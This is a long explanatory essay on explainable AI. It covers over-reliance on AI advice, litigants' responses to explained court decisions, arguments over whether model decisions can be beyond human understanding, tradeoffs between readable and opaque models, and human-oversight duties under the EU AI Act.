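A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI system that explained its advice than they did alone, but no better than people who received the advice without an explanation. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Explanations made no significant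 difference. These averages cover very different tasks, so they may hide cases where explanations helped and others where they did harm.

One likely reason for the weak results is over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice. An explanation helps a loan officer if it makes her more willing to accept good recommendations and less willing to accept bad ones. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

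A persuasive explanation can make a bank's figures look better while its officers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose the model is right about 90 of every 100 applicants, and an officer accepts 70% of its recommendations at random. She decides correctly in 66 cases, accepting 63 good recommendations and rejecting 3 bad ones. If a persuasive explanation raises her acceptance rate to 80%, she decides correctly in 74 cases but catches only two of the model's ten mistakes instead of three. The bank would record an eight-point improvement, yet it presumably employs her to catch those mistakes, since it could get 90 correct decisions by using the model alone.

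Professional training does not remove the problem. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' initial accuracy was 73%. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model's diagnosis came with an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The areas highlighted for these models had little to do with the disease, so they could have revealed the bias. But the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

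Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and they made the answer much easier to verify. People can follow a line through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but a loan officer has no comparable way to check that an applicant's debts will lead her to default.

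Results also vary in criminal justice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations in parole decisions. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that software had little or no effect on pretrial detention and sentencing. If judges mostly disregard the software's advice, over-reliance is not their main problem, and explaining the advice may change little.

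### Losing a case and receiving an explanation

The people in these experiments mostly used AI to make decisions. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead asked 859 British adults to imagine that they had lost a case in which the court had used AI, according to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group received no explanation. Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Brian Barry* lists a 2025 workshop paper, "Explanation matters", which appears to belong to the same project.

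All the answers were on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations clearly changed people's attitudes, though less than the press release's headline implies. If 4 is the neutral point, people who received an explanation were barely positive about the reliability of the process and still had little emotional confidence in it. They also remained more inclined to appeal than not. Because the case was imaginary, they didn't have to weigh legal fees against their chance of winning.

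The results may be good news for courts, as the researchers say. A litigant might want to appeal because she wrongly believes that a machine decided her case. If she learns that the program only summarised documents for the judge, she can sensibly drop that objection. She would save money, and the court would have more time for people with better grounds.

But the figures could equally mean that explanations discourage people who ought to appeal. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 50 would appeal, including 10 of the 20. With explanations, only 35 appeal. If those 35 include 18 of the people wronged, the explanations have helped people recognise bad decisions. If they include only 7, the explanations have persuaded some of the people wronged to give up. Appeals fall by the same amount in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would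 have to include some wrong decisions and see who appeals against those. The press release does not mention any such comparison, or any test of what the participants had understood.

Two details suggest that better judgment of their cases does not fully explain the participants' responses. A general explanation of how the AI works does not help a litigant judge whether the ruling against her was right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the more specific explanation did (0.93). The researchers also attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected. People could feel respected even if an explanation is wrong or omits the most doubtful step.

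Respect still matters for its own sake. Coeckelbergh argued that people are owed an answer even if they never appeal, and the Dublin participants evidently valued receiving one. Similarly, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that laypeople considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI's decision was easier to interpret and the litigant had a hearing. A hearing lets the litigant respond, which an explanatory letter does not.

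A court that counts a drop in appeals as a success has a reason to choose the most soothing explanation, just as a bank has a reason to mention the fault that an applicant cannot dispute. Legal scholars usually want explanations to help people challenge decisions. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the courts, warns that litigants may be unable to challenge important evidence or arguments if nobody explains the systems involved. By that standard, a court should worry if its explanations lead people with good grounds for appeal to accept defeat.

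The content of an explanation probably affects how much people can use it. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that current explanations mostly describe how a system works, and that the people it judges also need justifications. Vredenburgh similarly argued that the woman denied a job over her credit score can't dispute its use until she knows why the employer used it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) holds that people must understand the grounds for a decision and have a meaningful opportunity to contest it, and suggests that a letter could name the evidence an appeal would need. Such a letter might discourage people who lack that evidence from appealing and encourage those who have it.

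Many people never consider whether they have grounds to challenge a decision. In the Dutch survey, 19% of respondents said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. They mentioned rejected job applications, blocked accounts and refused loans, though some of these decisions may not have involved an algorithm. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the data protection authority and 39% did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point in it.

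## Whether some decisions are beyond human understanding in principle

The people in these experiments usually had minutes or hours, little training and no tools beyond the explanation itself. Their mistakes do not prove that a specialist with a month to spare would fail too. People who complain that nobody can understand a decision may mean any of four things:

- One person cannot grasp it unaided.
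- Nobody can grasp it in the time available.
- No group of people can grasp it, even with the best tools they have.
- No human being ever could, however much time, teaching and equipment they had.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and only the last implies that humans cannot understand a decision even in principle. The last claim would also matter most to the bank, because a court can order the bank to hire experts or take another month, but it would be pointless to order an explanation that no human could follow.

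When five or more inputs interact in a model, the limits of working memory prevent a person from following the decision in their head. These limits don't prove much more than that, because a loan officer with a spreadsheet can vary one input at a time and write down the results.

### Fifty-two days of reading

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Cambridge University to help officers decide what to do with people they had arrested. It used 34 facts about a suspect, mostly about past offences, to forecast whether the person would commit a serious offence, a lesser one or none in the next two years. HART consisted of 509 decision trees, each of which applied a series of tests to facts about the suspect and produced one of the three forecasts. HART's overall forecast was the one that the most trees produced.

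Scantamburlo and colleagues report that the trees contained nearly 4.5 million decision points. Reading one per second, day and night, would take 52 days. English police can normally hold a suspect for only 24 hours without charge, so no officer could read the whole model before acting on a forecast. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, give a lower figure of over 4.2 million, or about 49 days. They add that the police could publish every detail, but that understanding it fully would take a huge amount of time and effort.

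A single forecast takes much less time to trace, because it follows only one path through each tree. The trees averaged about 9,000 decision points each. In an evenly balanced tree of that size, a path passes through about 13 decision points, so an officer would have to check about 6,600 in all. This would take less than two hours at one per second.

She might still not know why the suspect got that forecast. If 200 trees voted for high risk, 190 for moderate and 119 for low, she could list the 200 paths that led to "high", but they would combine the same facts in many different ways. A hundred colleagues could read the entire model in under 13 hours, but each would know only a hundredth of it, and they would still have to work out what the winning votes had in common.

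HART therefore supports the claim about time, even though anyone can read its individual questions. It doesn't show that a team of statisticians with a year and good software would fail. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* attributes this to the resources needed to keep refining the model to satisfy legal and ethical oversight.

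### Steps that nobody could live long enough to follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a stricter limit in a 2009 paper on computer simulation. A process is opaque to someone if she doesn't know all the parts of it that are relevant to knowing about its result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all, however much she studies it.

By this definition, HART was not essentially opaque to a patient reader, since 52 days fits easily into a human life. A large language model with 32 billion parameters, however, performs roughly 64 billion multiplications and additions for each token it writes, and a person doing one a second would need about 2,000 years to finish. If every step is relevant, no human could know them all.

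Probably not every step is relevant. A physicist can explain why a tyre gets harder in the sun without following individual air molecules. Which elements are relevant depends on the question, and someone who asks why the bank refused her may need only a less detailed description, if a true one exists. Humphreys's argument supports the strongest of the four claims when applied to following a calculation step by step, but not when applied to every way of understanding its result.

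The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a coarser description always loses something. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations these systems could give. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines the first problem more exactly: for certain decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

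It is plausible that a full explanation of everything that contributed to some decisions is beyond human understanding. This doesn't apply to narrower questions, such as what an applicant would have scored without a late payment, because these can have short and exact answers.

Yampolskiy's second claim, the strongest of the four, is that people lack the intelligence to understand some explanations, however long they study them. He suggests measuring an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. But designing a machine learning system doesn't require understanding it, since engineers routinely build systems whose outputs they can't explain. Without an agreed way to measure the intelligence that understanding requires, nobody can use this idea to show that a particular decision is beyond human understanding.

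### How long it takes to find the shortest reason

Computer scientists have more definite results about the time it takes to find an explanation. They call a set of inputs a sufficient reason if their values settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are. For the lender that looked for only two faults, "no late payment" is a sufficient reason for approval, because such an applicant scores either 700 or 680 and passes either way. A sufficient reason for a refusal must name both faults. People usually want the smallest such set, because it gives them the shortest reason that still guarantees the decision.

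*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Pablo Barceló and colleagues, treats a model as a function that turns *n* yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. It measures interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about the model. One type of model is more interpretable than another, for that question, if answering it falls in an easier complexity class for the first type.

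The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear scorecard. A program can rank the attributes by how much they favour the decision, then take them from the top until the rest can no longer reverse it. The problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

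The ranking changes with the question. Suppose an applicant has filled in half a form, and the bank wants to know how many ways of completing it would lead to approval. A computer can count these quickly for a decision tree, but for a linear scorecard no method is known to be fast in every case. Engineers often call both types of model interpretable, but neither is easier to analyze for every question.

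These are worst-case results. A set of 34 yes-or-no inputs has about 17 billion possible subsets, which a computer might manage to search, but a set of 400 has more than 10¹²⁰. The bank could settle for a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, even if a shorter one exists. For a decision tree, a program can find such a reason quickly by testing inputs one at a time and dropping those that aren't necessary.

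The hardness results extend the claim about time to computers, since even a team with powerful machines may not find the best explanation before the court needs it. They don't support the strongest claim, because a reason with three inputs is just as easy to read however long the computer took to find it.

### More functions than descriptions

A counting argument comes closer to showing an absolute limit. Suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and the lender's model must either approve or refuse each set. With two options for each set, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models.

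Now suppose someone wants to describe the model exactly in fewer than 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters. She can use a formula, a rule list or plain English, provided that a computer could work out all 1,024 decisions from it. The number of available descriptions is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1

Each describes at most one model. The share of models with a description that short is therefore less than

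2¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 / 2²⁴ = 1 / 16,777,216

A plain list of a model's decisions takes 1,024 bits. For all but one in 16 million models, no description of what the model does is much shorter than that list.

A list of 1,024 decisions fits on a page or two, but its length doubles with every extra question. With 33 questions, a person reading one decision a second would need 272 years to finish the list. With 70, everyone now alive would need more than 4,000 years to read the list, even if they divided it among themselves. The argument establishes the strongest of the four claims for exact knowledge of almost all possible models of that size.

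Approximation hardly helps with these models. If the description may be wrong about ten of the 1,024 files, the same argument applies to descriptions shorter than 921 bits. Asking about a single applicant doesn't help much either, because in a model whose decisions are random, a sufficient reason for one decision usually has to name seven or eight of the ten answers.

### Why a learned model is not a random one

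The bank's model is not a random choice from all possible models. Its 400 yes-or-no inputs allow 2⁴⁰⁰ possible files, yet the whole model might fit into a few million bytes. The stored model is already an exact and extremely compressed description of its decisions. It is still uncertain whether someone could replace those few million bytes with something a person can read.

Learning also requires a pattern. If a model's decisions were random, someone who had seen 1,000 of the 1,024 would know nothing about the other 24. A credit model that predicts how new borrowers will behave must have picked up some regularity in how people repay. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that a successful model is incompressible. The regularity might still consist of thousands of small effects, and networks can also memorise noise, as one did when Bordt and colleagues trained it on random diagnoses.

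Some learned patterns match human ideas. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers.

Nobody is likely to prove that the bank's model has no short description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any given set of axioms, there is a length L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular object's shortest description is longer than L. A bank that calls its model incompressible can therefore report only that it has looked for a shorter version and not found one.

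A description's length is also an imperfect guide to whether people can understand it. The hash function that protects the bank's records takes only a page or two of code, but anyone who asks why a record produces a particular string can do little more than repeat the calculation. A list of a thousand unrelated rules is much longer, but a clerk could look up the one she needs.

### Understanding with the details left out

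Several philosophers argue that understanding doesn't require complete accuracy. In a 2022 paper, Will Fleisher compares the explanations that engineers compute for opaque models with idealisations in science. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but they help chemists understand how pressure depends on temperature. Similarly, a simple model that leaves out most of what a neural network does could help people understand the network.

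A good idealisation distorts only what doesn't matter for the question being asked. The additive model that came closest to the two-fault lender's scores got every decision right, even though all its scores were wrong. It would be useful to someone who wants to know who gets a loan, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how much a late payment affects the score.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes the related argument in a 2022 paper that scientists can learn about the world from an opaque model if they have enough evidence connecting what it detects to the thing they are studying. She thinks a lack of this evidence prevents understanding more than the model's complexity does. In 2024 she applied the test of good idealisation to common explanation methods and found that leading attribution methods and counterfactuals fail it. She objects that developers have not established which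 distortions are harmless, and she suggests remedies.

Idealisation considerably weakens the two stronger claims, because people may still understand a simplified account even if nobody can know every detail. But a scientist who uses the gas law knows that it becomes inaccurate at high pressure, while an applicant who receives a simplified account of the bank's model usually doesn't know where that account becomes unreliable. It might be unreliable for her own file.

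### Understanding spread across a team

People regularly build things that no individual fully understands. In 2015, two teams at the CERN laboratory published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors, and probably none of them could have explained every component of the detectors. If a group can understand something that none of its members does, then the failure of every individual expert to understand a decision doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding.

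Dividing the work is easiest when the parts of a system affect one another only in limited ways. The engineers who design an aircraft's wings need to know the weight and thrust of the engines, but not the shape of every turbine blade. In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon called such systems nearly decomposable and suggested that complex systems without this structure might be largely beyond human understanding.

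Training does not force a neural network to have separable parts. The effect of an applicant's rent may depend on dozens of other inputs, so a specialist in rent and a specialist in debts could both work carefully and still not be able to explain the refusal between them. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for parts that people can study separately, but so far it has succeeded on only some short prompts.

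Even a complete map of an AI system's parts might not be enough to understand it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) compares the problem to understanding the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its connections, but the map alone has not given them a meaningful understanding of how the nervous system works.

Models that are hard to divide in this way give some support to the claim that no group can understand them with today's tools. For a group to understand a model, someone must also be able to combine what the members know. If a judge asks how rent and debts together led to a refusal, it isn't enough for one witness to understand the rent and another the debts.

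### Teaching chess champions from AlphaZero's games

A system may also rely on concepts that people don't have yet but could learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with some of the world's best chess players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They treated a concept as a direction in the list of numbers, z, that AlphaZero's network computes for a chess position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with a worse one it had considered. They searched for a direction v, using as few of the numbers as possible, such that

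v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every position t

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from the worse one. The product measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the preferred continuation must show it at least as strongly as the worse one at every stage. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Many directions that satisfy this condition stand for familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore narrowed them down in three steps:

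1. They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Concepts found there probably emerged late in training.
2. They took an earlier version of the network that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.
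3. They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept better from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed the last two steps. Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of those that did. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have won world titles.

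Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a description of a concept or learned which puzzles belonged together. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

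| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, left Black's king exposed, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

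Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

The results are still good evidence that not every unfamiliar machine concept is permanently beyond people. But the researchers discarded most of the concepts before any human saw them, including those that were hard to teach to another version of AlphaZero. Those are probably also the hardest for people to learn, so the study doesn't rule out that some are beyond human understanding in principle. The pupils were also exceptional, with preparation that a loan applicant wouldn't have.

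The grandmasters learned to find certain moves, but that doesn't mean they could say why the moves were right. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two example positions for this concept have in common. Chess players can win games without being able to explain their moves, but a judge has to write down why a refusal was lawful.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for concepts of this kind because, they argue, familiar words mislead researchers. For example, OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a part of a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label encourages people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. A new word would remind them that the two probably differ in ways nobody has studied yet.

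They also argue that useful words have the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair in one room would rarely be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a list of a network's parameters is too detailed, and a test score alone is too general. People can also combine a good word with others, as they combine "house" with "boat".

As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model, using examples of better and worse responses. Adding one of the new words to a prompt let them control the length of the response, and adding another made responses more varied. They also made a word for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people could study the responses it produced and learn what that concept includes.

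The first two words show that people can direct a model more precisely, though someone can use such a word without understanding what happens inside the network. The third is closer to an explanation, but people still have to work out its meaning from examples. If the bank coined a word for a pattern in its model and put it in a refusal letter, an applicant would learn nothing from it, though an auditor who had studied hundreds of examples might find it very useful.

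One objection to coining new words is that people can always describe a new idea in a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but they think it would be too cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of using the word. If so, new words mainly save time and mental effort. They help with the two weaker claims, that one person can't understand a decision unaided and that people can't understand it in the time available, and they may let groups communicate better.

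Both papers say that a learner can master only what lies just beyond her present ability, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Each lesson extends what she can learn next, so a concept out of reach today may be within reach in ten years. But a lifetime may not be long enough for all the lessons, so the strongest claim could be true of some concepts even if every step towards them were teachable.

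### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians have already faced results that they can confirm but not follow. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking them. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole argument, so people had to accept part of it as they would an experimental result.

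Later work made the result more certain without making it much easier to understand. In 1997, another group reduced the number of cases to 633. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced that he had written the proof in a formal language and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step. Anyone who trusts that program and the formal statement of the theorem can be confident that four colours are enough, but the check still doesn't provide a short reason why.

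Other proofs are far longer. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek split the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contained three numbers with a² + b² = c². They proved by computer that no such split exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which a person reading one byte a second would need more than six million years to finish. Somebody could still discover a proof short enough to read.

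AI systems could make unread proofs common in mathematics. Suppose a model produced 700 manuscripts in a month, each with a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets software check proofs. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need more than 13 years to read them all. This would support the claim that people lack the time to understand every proof, but not the stronger claims, because she might well understand any proof she chose to study.

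Checking can replace understanding when someone has stated exactly what needs to be true. A program might prove that changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the bank's decision, and a judge could rely on that proof without knowing how the model works. But the proof would cover only what people had thought to specify. If the model used the applicant's postcode as a substitute for ethnicity, the proof would still be valid, and somebody would have to understand the model well enough to suspect the postcode.

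## Designing and governing systems around the limits of understanding

A bank that cannot explain its model could have chosen a different one. The limits on what people can understand therefore affect which models it should buy, how large they may be and what the staff who supervise them need to know. These limits also raise the question of what should happen when a bank or hospital uses a system that nobody can explain.

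### Choosing a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation always matched the opaque model, a bank could use the explanation in place of the model. A simpler explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a loan applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. This is a strong objection to explanations that approximate the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a narrow statement about how one change to the applicant's file would have affected her score.

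Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. A learning program called CORELS produced a rival model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

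On data from Broward County, Florida, the short model and the one that uses a 130-entry form had similar error rates. The short model is also harder to misapply because it has fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, the comparison shows that a long and secret questionnaire was no more accurate than three rules, but not that three rules can match the best machine learning. For that second claim, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which readable and opaque learned models performed about equally well. The rules also show that a readable model can be objectionable. Anyone can see that the first rule counts against every man under 21, and a lender that used such a rule would probably be breaking the law.

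### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as loan files. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Standard comparisons don't measure this benefit because every model gets the same fixed data.

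Researchers have since run much larger comparisons. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which ranked 16 types of model on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, was less encouraging. The best model, a combination of neural networks, scored 1569, compared with 1292 for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can include some pairs of inputs, and 919 for linear models. The 277-point gap between the first two means that the neural networks should win on about five datasets out of six.

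Elo ratings show how often a model wins, but not by how much. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report accuracy on four collections of datasets:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
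| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The boosting machine nearly matches CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, except on TALENT. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. TabICLv2 is a "foundation model", a network trained on many other tables that can make predictions about a new one from labelled examples. Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models do especially well on small datasets. The researchers gave each model at most 1,600 training examples, so the gap might be different for a bank with a million past loans.

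Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.78 against 0.82 for the best opaque model on one dataset, but 0.36 against 0.97 on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no questions, so a bank can't safely predict which method will suit its own data. It also found that methods designed to search for very short models take much longer to train.

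Rudin is right that readable models aren't inevitably less accurate, but recent opaque models are often more accurate. If a bank's readable model is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than an opaque one, it will make 1,500 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions. The bank has to weigh these against the mistakes that its staff and applicants could catch by reading the model.

### Models that are only partly readable

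Some researchers try to combine the accuracy of foundation models with readable formulas. Eisenberg and colleagues' model, TICL³, came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. It first fits a linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for all the training examples. For each new applicant, it then finds up to 400 past cases that the foundation model represents as similar to hers. It fits a second linear formula to the errors the first one made on those cases. Her result is the sum of the two formulas, so her letter could state exactly how much each fact contributed.

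But the formula doesn't show why the model compared her with those 400 people. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that an input with a coefficient of zero can still affect the result, because it may influence which cases the model selects. Her postcode could therefore contribute nothing to the formula but still determine whom the model compares her with. This hidden step matters a great deal because, on ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the second formula raised this to 89.9%.

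*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a related design that predicts a weighted average of past outcomes and displays the weights. The paper reports that the design's accuracy is within 0.2% of that of the opaque model it is based on. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most, but not what made them similar to the applicant. A regulator that accepts only "interpretable" models would have to decide whether models like these qualify.

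### Putting a price on complexity

Rudin gives a formula for limiting a model's size. The program looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the developer will give up to remove one rule. Suppose a model with three rules is wrong in 22% of cases and a model with eight is wrong in 19%. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 0.25 and 0.27, so the program selects the three-rule model. If λ is 0.005, the totals are 0.235 and 0.23, so it selects the eight-rule model.

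The formula doesn't determine λ, so somebody at the bank has to decide how much accuracy a shorter model is worth. That person can be asked to justify the decision, just like the choice of cut-off. A legal limit on the number of factors would take this choice away from the bank, but the bank could easily evade it by merging 50 facts into a "stability index" and counting that as one factor. A limit on how many inputs may interact would fit the evidence on working memory better.

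A bank can also restrict how its model behaves, for example by requiring that a longer credit history never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. An applicant would then know that waiting another month can't count against her, which SHAP could not guarantee. She wouldn't need to understand the rest of the model, although someone would have to check that the restriction holds.

### One refusal, three explanations

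Even a readable model doesn't provide one explanation that suits everybody. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, notes that regulators, clinicians, insurers and patients need different information about the same medical system. She recommends combining explanations of single outputs with explanations of the whole model. The lender that refused an applicant with both a late payment and a short credit history might prepare three accounts:

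| Forum | What it has to decide | What the lender provides |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to correct her file, appeal or wait | Both faults, a statement that neither would have led to refusal alone, and the source of the late-payment record |
| Auditor | Whether the model treats applicants acceptably | The formula, error rates for different groups, and the evidence for deducting 70 extra points when both faults occur |
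| Court | Whether the lender broke a duty to this applicant | Her file as the model received it, the model version, a replay, and the names of those who approved the deduction |

The Dutch draft guidelines recommend layers of detail for the applicant, but here each forum gets different evidence, so the lender might give them inconsistent explanations. An auditor should therefore be able to compare a sample of letters with the formula. If the letters always mention the short history and never the late payment, she will notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

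Finzel also describes "explanatory dialogues", in which people ask follow-up questions. An applicant could ask what would happen if the late payment were removed, then ask about her credit history. Lenders may object that people would learn to game the model. Rudin replies that a model people can game is probably a bad one, because improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her argument holds for paying off debts but is weaker for facts that are merely correlated with reliability, such as owning a landline.

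### What an overseer has to understand

Many organisations will keep their opaque model and put a person in charge of it. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* web page reproduces as amended, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong,
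- remain aware that she may rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this expressly requires the overseer to know how the model reached a particular score. She could meet the first requirement by knowing that the model is unreliable for applicants under 25 and recognising applications from that group. The meaning of "interpret correctly" is less clear. It could mean only knowing that a score of 612 stands for a 9% risk of default, which is possible with an opaque model, or it could mean knowing why this applicant received 612, which is not possible with many opaque models. The first reading fits the wording better, since the article refers to the system's relevant capacities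 rather than to its reasons.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The rule suits face matches, which people can check against a photograph, better than it would suit credit scores.

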